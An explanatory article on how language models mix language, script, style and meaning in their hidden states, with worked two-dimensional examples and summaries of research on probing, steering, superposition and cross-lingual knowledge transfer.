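# Entangled features in language models: how language, script, style and meaning mix in hidden states

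## What does it mean for features to be entangled in a hidden state?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and does its work on those. The vector that it holds for one small piece of text at one stage of processing is a hidden state. A single hidden state carries what the text says, and also the language, the script and the style of the writing. Two such properties are entangled when they mix, so that it is hard to detect or change one without disturbing the other. Here is one sentence in four versions:

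| Version | Sentence | Language | Script | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual English | It's raining today. | English | Latin | casual |
| Hindi | आज बारिश हो रही है। | Hindi | Devanagari | casual |
| Romanized Hindi | aaj barish ho rahi hai | Hindi | Latin | casual |
| Formal English | Rainfall is occurring today. | English | Latin | formal |

All four report the same weather, so they share their semantic content, which is whatever a good translation or paraphrase preserves. Their language, script, wording and style are surface form. Going from casual English to Devanagari changes language and script at once. Going from casual to formal English changes only wording and style, though "rainfall" may not mean exactly the same thing as "raining".

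Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters when it usually uses another script. It is especially useful for research because romanized Hindi shares its language with Devanagari Hindi and its script with English. If some part of a model is active on Hindi in Devanagari but not on the same Hindi in Latin letters, that part does not track the language independently of its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) bases an experiment on this comparison.

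### From text to hidden state

Before a language model processes a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. Language and script affect how many tokens a sentence becomes. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations. Hindi took 4.78 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1.57 times as many with that of the later GPT-4o. Hindi in Latin letters took 0.40 times as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari with GPT-4's tokenizer, and 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's. Since each token has its own hidden states, two versions of a sentence often have different numbers of them, and anyone comparing the versions has to choose which hidden states to compare. A common choice is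 those of the last token.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets out the steps that follow. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream, a term that Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The hidden state after a given layer is the value of that sum at that point:

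hidden state = embedding + everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far

After the last layer, an output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model adds information about language, script and style to the same hidden state as information about meaning, because the design reserves no separate channel for them.

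### Reading and changing a hidden state

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here h is the hidden state, each a is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the text. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists language identity and sentiment among the simple attributes that fit this description. The description is an idealization. Braun thinks the strong version, that nearly all features are directions, is almost certainly false, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well.

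The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If one of the vectors has length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it. If both have length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. A linear probe takes the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector and checks whether the result passes a threshold. If the probe works, the information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Verma and colleagues found that probes could read structural properties of languages more easily in deeper layers, yet the models' generated text depended most on units that stayed the same when the surface form changed.

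The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-2-13B was asked to rewrite the Hindi word for "rain" from Devanagari into Cyrillic. In the middle-to-upper layers, the lens showed Latin-letter pieces of the word, "bar" and "ari", before the Cyrillic ones appeared.

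A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a dictionary of 65,536 directions. The encoder computes a strength for every direction and keeps only the 20 largest. The decoder then multiplies each of those strengths by its direction and adds up the results. People can look at which texts activate a direction and try to name it. Beckmann and Queloz warn that researchers still dispute whether SAEs recover the features a model actually uses.

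Some neurons and SAE features, called language-associated units, are active mostly on text in one language. To compare two sets of these units, such as those for Devanagari Hindi and those for romanized Hindi, researchers use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of five that share two members have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. An overlap of zero does not by itself establish that the sets are separate, because two sets of SAE features can have no members in common and still write into the hidden state in similar directions. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) therefore also compares the features' directions.

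The remaining two tools, steering and erasure, change hidden states. Steering adds a vector to them while the model runs to change its output. A popular choice of vector is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state over texts that have a property minus the average over texts that lack it. In an example Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing its "Golden Gate Bridge" SAE feature at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Erasure changes hidden states so that a property can no longer be read from them. Its simplest form projects out a direction u of length 1 by subtracting the component of the hidden state h along u, leaving h − (h·u)u.

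### Three senses of entanglement

Papers use the word "entangled" for three different things, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from not saying which.

Two properties are statistically entangled when they occur together in the data more often than they would by chance. For example, Devanagari text is almost never English, so script predicts language. The strength of the entanglement depends on the texts. A sentence's language carries a lot of information about its content in web text, because people write about different things in different languages, but none in a collection that includes every sentence in every language.

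Two features are geometrically entangled when their directions in the model's vector space are not perpendicular. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) measures this entanglement by the absolute value of the cosine between the two directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a "causal inner product", which replaces the ordinary dot product and treats concepts that do not interfere with each other as perpendicular. Directions that are entangled under the dot product can therefore be perpendicular under the causal inner product.

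Two properties are functionally entangled when changing one changes how the model behaves with respect to the other. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures this by steering one behaviour and recording how much others change. Its main score squares the changes, which removes the distinction between good and bad ones, so the paper also counts them by sign. Of 990 changes in behaviours outside the target, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero.

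Statistical, geometric and causal entanglement often occur together. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) measured all three in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They used a survey in which people rated 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, and found that many of the scales were correlated. They then built a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites in the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosines between these directions closely matched the correlations in the survey, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of numbers. Finally, they pushed a word's embedding along one scale and asked the model about another. Moving "winter" towards beautiful, for example, also moved it towards kind in the model's answers. These side effects were larger for scales with larger cosines between them,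 reaching about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pairing. Steering a model along one of two axes of cultural values also moved it along the other. In survey data, the two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries.

Features can be geometrically entangled without being statistically entangled. If a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions (superposition), some feature directions must overlap, even if the properties they represent are unrelated in the data. Geometric entanglement also need not bring functional entanglement with it. Braun claims that only perpendicular features can change independently, but a small example shows that this is too strong.

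### A two-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states have just two coordinates. Let the language direction be u = (1, 0) and the content direction be v = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6, so the two features are geometrically entangled. A text with content strength 3 and language strength 0 has the hidden state 3v = (1.8, 2.4).

Suppose a later layer reads the content by taking the dot product with v. On the original state it gets the correct value, 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3. Adding 2u to steer the language moves the state to (3.8, 2.4) and raises the content reading to 4.2, even though the content hasn't changed. Projecting out u instead leaves (0, 2.4), and the reading falls to 1.92, or 64% of the correct value.

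If c is the cosine between the two directions, steering by a units along u adds a × c to the reading along v, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Erasing u leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the content reading, here 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. As the directions approach a right angle, the side effect of erasure shrinks faster than that of steering. At a cosine of 0.3, steering by 2 still adds 0.6, while erasure removes only 9% of the content. But these small losses add up when many directions are erased at once. Projecting out ten mutually perpendicular directions, each at a cosine of 0.3 with v, would remove 90% of the content.

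All this assumes that the later layer reads with v. Suppose that it reads with w = (0, 1.25) instead. This vector is perpendicular to u, so language cannot affect it, and its length makes up for the part of v that it ignores. The results are quite different:

| | Hidden state | Reading with v | Reading with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 3 |
| After steering by 2u | (3.8, 2.4) | 4.2 | 3 |
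| After projecting out u | (0, 2.4) | 1.92 | 3 |

Both columns use the same directions, with a cosine of 0.6, but the side effects are gone in the last column. Non-perpendicular directions cause side effects only if later layers read in a way that picks up both features. Garg and colleagues put this in general terms by giving each feature two vectors, a representation vector along which the model writes the feature and a probe vector used to read it. Interference depends on the dot product of one feature's probe vector with another feature's representation vector, so the angle between the two representation vectors does not determine it. SAEs have both kinds of vector, since the encoder reads features and the decoder writes them. Garg and colleagues argue that this explains some of the confusion over which set of weights holds the "true" features.

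Changing the language can change how a model handles content even when the two directions are perpendicular, and so not geometrically entangled. Suppose language lies along u = (1, 0) and content along (0, 1), and a later layer reads the content by taking the dot product of the hidden state with (0.5, 1). A hidden state of (0, 3) gives a reading of 3. Steering by 2u changes the state to (2, 3) and raises the reading to 4, although the content component is still 3.

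Erasing a direction can also produce a false language reading. In the original example, a clean reader for language is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 on u and 0 on v. It correctly gives 0 on the original state and gives 2 after steering, but it gives −1.8 after u is projected out. The text had no language component to remove, so the projection removed the part of the content that lay along u, which this reader registers as a negative amount of language.

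One reason a model might not use readers like w is that they amplify noise. To get the right answer without picking up u, w must be longer than 1, and its length grows as the two directions get closer, from 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 to about 3.2 at 0.95. The reader multiplies noise and other features along its direction by the same factor. Garg and colleagues prove a version of this for many features. If all representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and recovery is nearly exact, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Miller and colleagues instead assume that the model reads with the feature directions themselves, as v does here, and their bound on the side effects of an edit grows with the squared cosines between features.

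### Which reader does a real model resemble?

Training a probe tends to produce a direction like w in the example above, for a reason Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose that true and false statements differ along one direction, and that the statements also vary along a second direction that is not perpendicular to it. A probe trained by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier, tilts away from the second direction to reduce the interference. If the second property is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out when we subtract the mean hidden state of one group from that of the other. The mean difference therefore gives the direction along which truth varies, which is v in the example.

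Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the steering effects of a series of directions, from a probe-like one to the mean difference, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They held the amount of disturbance to unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness, the direction that detected the property best had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect on the models' answers. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction that detects a property well may therefore steer it poorly, and a probe's direction should not be used as the feature's own direction when computing a cosine.

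None of this shows what the later layers do, because the researcher chose the probe. The side effects that Kozlowski and colleagues measured are more direct evidence. They grow in proportion to the cosine, as the steering rule predicts, which suggests that the later layers read along directions closer to v. But the scales with overlapping directions are also the scales that people correlate, which could explain the side effects instead. A model that has learned from its training text that beautiful things tend to be kind could connect the two in its later layers even if the directions were perpendicular. Language and content offer a cleaner test, because whether it is raining does not depend on whether someone reports it in Hindi or in English.

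## Why would a model mix meaning with language and script?

Three things push training away from storing language and content along perpendicular directions, which would let a model read each without disturbing the other. A model has limited room for features, the language of a text helps predict its content, and some overlaps between features themselves carry information.

### Limited room

A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a model uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of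 the time, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Any active feature then causes small false readings of its neighbours, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. The networks removed much of this interference by subtracting a small amount from each reading and setting negative results to zero. This works only when few features are active at once, because the false readings from many features add up.

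Crowding of this kind explains less about language than one might expect. In 3,072 dimensions, the width of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. By the rule for erasure in the two-dimensional example, removing one would weaken the other by less than 0.1%. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if the next layer reads them only with dot products. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with heavy superposition, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, so wider models should suffer less. A feature such as "this is English" is also active on much of the training text, and in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, when one feature was active more often than the others, the other directions moved away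 from it.

The network arranged correlated features differently. When two features always appeared together, training placed them at right angles if there was enough space, and otherwise side by side. When space was shortest, the network stored only their sum. Features that never appeared together ended up pointing in opposite directions. Hindi and Devanagari usually appear together, so on this account they should lie side by side or merge if space is short. Hindi and English seldom share a sentence, so they should point away from each other.

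Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that placing correlated features side by side can be useful in itself. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia text. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each of these lists of zeros and ones into a few hundred numbers and to reconstruct it. Its reading for word i is

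reading = ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here f is 1 if a word is in the passage and 0 if it is not, w is the word's direction, b is an offset, the sum runs over all the other words, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the words whose directions overlap with word i's usually appear when it does, the sum raises the reading when it should be high, rather than adding noise as in the older account. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. For example, "December" helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". The autoencoder could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction.

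Language and script could share a direction in the same way. Suppose a model represents "Hindi" and "Devanagari" with the same vector of length 0.71, so that both squared lengths and the dot product are 0.5. On Hindi text in Devanagari, each reading is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. This uses one dimension instead of two and halves the total squared length of the vectors. On romanized Hindi, however, both readings are 0.5, and the hidden state would be the same if the text had the script without the language. Separate directions are more useful when the training text contains more romanized Hindi, so language and script should merge less in that case.

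Elhage and colleagues saw correlated features at right angles, while Prieto and colleagues saw them aligned, because their data differed. In the older experiments, correlated features switched on together but varied independently in strength, so merging them lost information. In real text, a few broad themes account for much of which words appear, and a few shared directions can capture those themes. Alignment was also most prominent when compression was tight or when training penalized large weights, a common practice called weight decay. Clusters of related words stood out in an autoencoder with 200 dimensions, weakened in one with 800, and came back when the researchers added weight decay. This shows that text statistics can produce such overlaps, but not how large they are in a language model, because an autoencoder only copies its input and this one ignored word order.

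### Language as a clue to content

Mixing language with content can also help a model predict the next word. If a Spanish sentence gives the birthplace of someone with an unfamiliar name, Madrid is a better guess than Munich. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied how such clues affect the hidden states of language models with only about 2 million parameters.

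The experiment used thousands of invented facts about people's cities and years of birth and death, written in two invented languages. Each language consisted of sentence templates built from random words, and the two had no template words in common. Names, cities and years were written the same way in both. Depending on the run, between 0 and 30% of the facts were parallel, meaning they appeared in both languages. The models saw each remaining fact in only one language and were tested on whether they could complete it in the other.

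Every model recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language it had learned them in. Recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. It rose with the share of parallel facts and also depended on the kind of fact. For example, one model transferred years perfectly between languages, but not cities.

Early in training, the models that transferred badly had similar hidden states for text in the same language, rather than for text about the same fact. Such a model represents "born in Madrid" with partly different vectors in the two languages, rather than with a common representation of the fact plus a separate component for language.

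Blum and colleagues measured this with a language unification score. They took the hidden states at the token just before the answer, joined those from all layers into one long vector, and computed

unification score = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X is the set of vectors for different wordings of one fact in one language, Y is the set for the same fact in the other language, and sim is the average cosine between members of the two sets. If different wordings have an average cosine of 0.8 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than changing the wording.

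Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with recall in the other language. It was also about as good as a small set of cross-language test questions for choosing which run to keep. But an untrained model also scores about 1, because it does not yet distinguish anything, so the score means little unless the model has learned the facts. Runs with more parallel facts also transferred better, so the correlation alone does not show that unified hidden states cause the transfer.

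The researchers got closer to a cause by changing the data. By chance, some cities and years were more common in one language than in the other. Starting from data with few parallel facts, they added the same new facts in two ways. To make a balanced dataset, they added each fact in the language where its city or year was rarer, until the counts matched. To make an imbalanced one, they added each fact in the language where its city or year was already more common. Cross-language recall was consistently worst with the imbalanced data. Balancing improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages.

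Blum and colleagues use "informativeness" to mean how well the language predicts the answer. Early in training, before a model can retrieve facts about the person, guessing from the language reduces its errors. Once it has learned the fact, the language no longer helps. Yet at the end of training, language still accounted for more of the variation in hidden states in the imbalanced models than in the balanced ones. An early shortcut can therefore leave language mixed into the representation of facts after the shortcut stops being useful.

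Extractability, the other property they identify, is how easily a model can identify the language of its input. With a tokenizer that made each word one token, any template word revealed the language. A tokenizer that split text into characters made the languages harder to tell apart. Since changing the tokenizer changes other things too, the researchers also compared two datasets with the same character tokenizer. The templates of both languages were in lower case in one dataset, while one language was in capitals in the other. Recall across languages was better when both were in lower case, at every share of parallel facts. More templates per language also helped when no single token revealed the language. Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, did not help.

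This gives a reason to expect trouble across scripts, because a single Greek letter is enough to identify Greek. To look for the effect in real models, Blum and colleagues tested four open ones with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the tokens each model uses for English and for another language, and compared it with how consistently the model answers factual questions in the two languages. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. Vocabulary overlap explained 80% of the variance in cross-language accuracy for facts that came from Italian, but less than 1% for those from Japanese or Chinese. Languages with many tokens in common also tend to share names and related words, which could help for reasons other than extractability.

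A later experiment suggests that informativeness and extractability are not the whole explanation. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text of larger models and varied how often each appeared in each language. They fitted

accuracy in A = α + β_A × exposures in A + β_B × exposures in B

and took 100 × β_B/β_A as the value of seeing a fact in language B when the question comes in language A. At 100%, an exposure in either language is worth the same. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters.

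They then replaced Arabic with a copy of English in which every token had a new number. The copy has the same grammar and word statistics as the original, so a text's content is almost unrelated to which version it is in. The score was still −2.6%, which is zero within the noise. The model had learned two similar sets of embeddings without matching the corresponding words.

Making the languages harder to tell apart did not help either. When both copies of English used the same token numbers for different words, the score stayed at −2.6%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave a score of −0.3%. For a large gain, tokens had to share a meaning as well as a number. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, while keeping the Arabic grammar and word order, raised the score to 12.6%. Shuffling the dictionary brought it back down to 3.0%.

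The two sets of results fit together if making language less informative or harder to identify helps only when the two languages already share some tokens with the same meaning. In Blum and colleagues' data, every name, city and year had the same tokens in both languages, so a link existed from the start, and the experiments changed how much training used it. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, the copies of English had no tokens in common.

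Natural corpora resemble the imbalanced data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subjects of their test facts. Most facts the model had learned about those subjects in English did not carry over to Persian, and facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world hardly carried over at all. These people and places are orders of magnitude rarer in the English text, so the model may have learned the facts about them poorly. The experiment does not rule out this explanation, which is simpler than reliance on language as a clue.

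### Overlap that carries meaning

Interference and shortcuts are both side effects of learning under constraints. A third view is that models place related concepts in overlapping directions because the concepts are related. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) traces this view to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who argued that such overlap lets a network generalize. If the directions for "kind" and "beautiful" overlap, what the network learns about kind things partly applies to beautiful ones.

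The scales that Kozlowski and colleagues studied in Gemma's embeddings support this view. Many pairs of scales had a cosine below 0.05, but a large share lay between 0.1 and 0.3, well above the roughly 0.02 expected from random directions. Vectors in a language model are not spread evenly in all directions, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but chance would not explain why the cosines follow human ratings. Whitening rescales the space so that every direction varies equally and none are correlated. It lowered the match between the model's word positions and people's ratings by about 20%, so the overlap held information about what the words mean.

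Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the embedding test in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, using 360 words and 32 scales. The cosine between two scales again predicted how closely people's ratings on them correlated. If the scales were perpendicular, any three directions could account for only about 9% of their variance. The three main directions accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger. Steering along one scale again shifted the others in proportion to their cosine with it. These side effects were much weaker in the larger model, but so was the effect on the steered scale. The larger model was therefore less responsive to steering in general, and its features were not necessarily less entangled.

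If the overlap between features is noise, editing one feature should slightly disturb unrelated features, with no pattern related to their meanings, and a cleaner direction should remove these side effects without losing any of the feature's meaning. If the overlap is meaningful, the side effects should fall mainly on related features, an editor can predict them from the cosines, and removing them takes away part of what the feature means. For scales such as kind–cruel, the evidence favours meaningful overlap. Training models or SAE dictionaries to have less overlap could therefore remove information as well as interference.

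If the overlap between features is meaningful, steering a model towards Hindi should affect content linked to Hindi speakers, such as Indian cities, more than content about rain. The view that overlap comes from limited room makes the same prediction if Hindi text mentions Indian cities more often, because constructive interference aligns features that occur together. The autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues formed clusters of related words from co-occurrence alone. "Related in meaning" and "correlated in the training text" may therefore be two descriptions of the same overlap. In practice, both views predict side effects where the properties go together.

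The languages in the training data can also affect how a model relates English concepts to one another. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 matched models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They aligned the models' vectors using 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts lay between opposites such as red and white. These positions differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between two English-only models with different random starting points, even when the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same amount of English. The difference was small at the input and largest, on average, in the middle layers. English may have picked up associations from the other language, or the model may have rearranged its English concepts just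 to fit two languages into the same weights.

### From 2 million parameters to billions

The models of Blum and colleagues are better evidence of which properties of the data matter than of how strongly a large model separates its languages. Training versions a tenth and ten times the size made little difference, but even the largest had only about 20 million parameters. The researchers also used only two languages, neither with a grammar, and each question required a single fact.

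Separation does not simply disappear as models get larger. Gaber and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that going from 360 million to 7 billion parameters raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 5.9%, but left the score for the two copies of English at about zero. Some earlier work had found that gaps in knowledge between languages narrow in larger models. Gaber and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their score, which divides by how well the model learns from the language of the question. A larger model that learns everything better can answer more questions in both languages without sharing more between them.

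Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, measured how storing the same knowledge separately affects models. They trained models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on up to eight copies of English, each with its own tokens. With eight copies, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to predict text with a given accuracy. At all six sizes tested, the final models were also worse than those trained on one copy. The penalty disappeared when matching tokens started with identical embeddings, so the models could have shared one solution across the copies, but ordinary training did not produce it. This limits how much a lack of space can explain, because storing the same knowledge eight times is very wasteful, yet the resulting shortage of space did not make the models merge the copies.

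Real languages are easier to connect than these copies because they share numbers, names and loanwords. Even so, Howe and Wingate found that models trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia predicted text only slightly better with a shared tokenizer than with two completely separate ones. Their models had 87 to 620 million parameters and were trained only briefly, and they make no claim about larger ones.

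For large models in current use, the evidence is observational. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) analysed how reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, handle questions about local knowledge from around the world. After accounting for the model's ability and the question's difficulty, the main predictor of failure was a difference in script, rather than in language or language family, as extractability predicts. But giving the models the key names in their original language helped most with questions that crossed scripts, and training two models to reason about how names might be transliterated narrowed the gap. So some of these failures come from not connecting a name with its spelling in another script, and the model may still be able to retrieve the fact itself.

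## Do the middle layers hold meaning apart from language?

The failures of transfer described so far suggest that models store much of their knowledge separately for each language. Other research suggests instead that a model converts text in any language into a shared form by its middle layers, does most of its processing on that form, and selects words in a particular language only in its late layers.

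### Where the idea comes from

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was almost 90% English. They gave the models four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur", and applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer. Intermediate layers favoured the English word "flower", and only the last few layers favoured the correct answer, 花.

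In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases. Up to layer 40, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, it concentrated the probability on a few tokens, and the English word was more likely than the Chinese one. From layer 71, the Chinese word was more likely. The two smaller models behaved similarly, and all three showed a similar pattern when filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the models only had to repeat a Chinese word, its probability rose alongside that of the English word.

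Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space", rather than translating the input into English, thinking in English and translating back. In their account, this space lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. They measured how closely the hidden states align with the vectors of output tokens, on a scale where 100% is the typical alignment of one token's vector with the others. The hidden states scored about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Much of what the hidden states contain is therefore invisible to the logit lens.

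In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to ordinary text and other models. They compared the last-token hidden states of 5,260 pairs of professionally translated English and Chinese sentences. The cosine similarity between translations reached more than 0.8, and was clearly higher than the similarity between mismatched sentences only in the middle layers.

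The similarity between translations needs to be compared with the similarity between unrelated sentences. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that English and Finnish sentences overlapped heavily in the middle layers even in a model trained without any translated text. But the cosine between a Finnish sentence and a random English one followed the same pattern across layers, so a high cosine alone is weak evidence of shared meaning. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) subtracts the cosine for unrelated sentences and still finds translations more alike, most clearly in the middle layers.

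The language the lens shows depends on the training data. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the lens favored the Chinese translation when the text was English. Wu and colleagues found no dominant language in BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, and the top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Translations still had similar hidden states in BLOOM, so a shared space does not need a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from models trained on different mixtures of languages.

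### Language is still readable in every layer

The language of a text is easy to recover from the middle layers, so they don't discard it. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, then averaged the results over all sentences in each language to get a language mean. Finally, they checked which of the three language means each sentence was closest to.

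At layers 1, 8 and 16, about 99% of sentences were closest to the mean of their own language. The lowest figure for any language at any layer was 96.5%. In a repeat with TED talk transcripts, the lowest figure was 92%. The Spanish and Portuguese clusters overlapped more in layer 8 than in layer 16, so separation by language dipped slightly in the middle of the model.

Martins and Dunn also trained a classifier to identify the language of a sentence from its averaged hidden states, using 5,000 sentences from each of about 200 languages. They scored it by F1, which combines how many of a language's sentences the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language. The average score was 0.91 out of 1 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, scored at least 0.99 at every layer. Hindi scored at most 0.77 because the classifier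 confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. The classifier may therefore rely partly on script.

Another experiment used 70 short strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of each language accepted them as their own language. In the first three layers, most strings were nearer the Portuguese mean. From layer 4 to layer 14, most were nearer the Spanish mean, except at layer 8, where 77% were nearer the Portuguese mean. Martins and Dunn interpret this as a general lean towards Spanish.

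The results from the last two layers are a reason for caution. At layer 15, every string was nearest the French mean, even those that followed a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence. The means came from parliamentary speeches, and the distances in these layers evidently reflected a difference other than language between the speeches and the short strings, perhaps length or register.

In a more informative test, Martins and Dunn put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each string, then averaged the hidden states of only the string's tokens. This average moved relative to the mean for each language, and moved least in the first and last layers. Since the string's tokens were identical each time, the difference must have come from the context, through attention. The middle layers therefore update the language that a token's spelling suggests, as well as carrying it along.

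Other models separate languages even more as depth increases. In *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Basirat (2025) measured how much information the hidden states carry about which language a text is in. In BLOOM and the similar mGPT, this information increased from layer to layer. By the top of BLOOM, each language occupied its own region, with clusters inside it for nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Models of an older type, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, lost information about the language in their middle layers and regained some near the top. Basirat found little sign that any of these models relied on a dominant language to process the others.

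### Why both findings can be right

Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, the first for language and the second for content. Sentence A is at (5, 2) in English and at (−5, 2) in Spanish. An unrelated sentence, B, is at (5, −2) in English and at (−5, −2) in Spanish. The language means are then (5, 0) for English and (−5, 0) for Spanish. Subtracting each language's mean from its own sentences removes the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged:

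| Distance from English A to | Original hidden states | After subtracting each language mean |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish A, its translation | 10 | 0 |
| English B, unrelated | 4 | 4 |
| Spanish B, unrelated | 10.8 | 4 |

English A is much closer to an unrelated English sentence than to its translation, and every sentence lies nearest the mean of its own language, as Martins and Dunn found. But English A is closer to its translation than to an unrelated Spanish sentence, which is the kind of comparison Wu and colleagues made. Subtracting each language's mean makes the translations coincide. The four points pass both tests because the first measures whether language separates the sentences, and the second measures whether content still matches across that separation.

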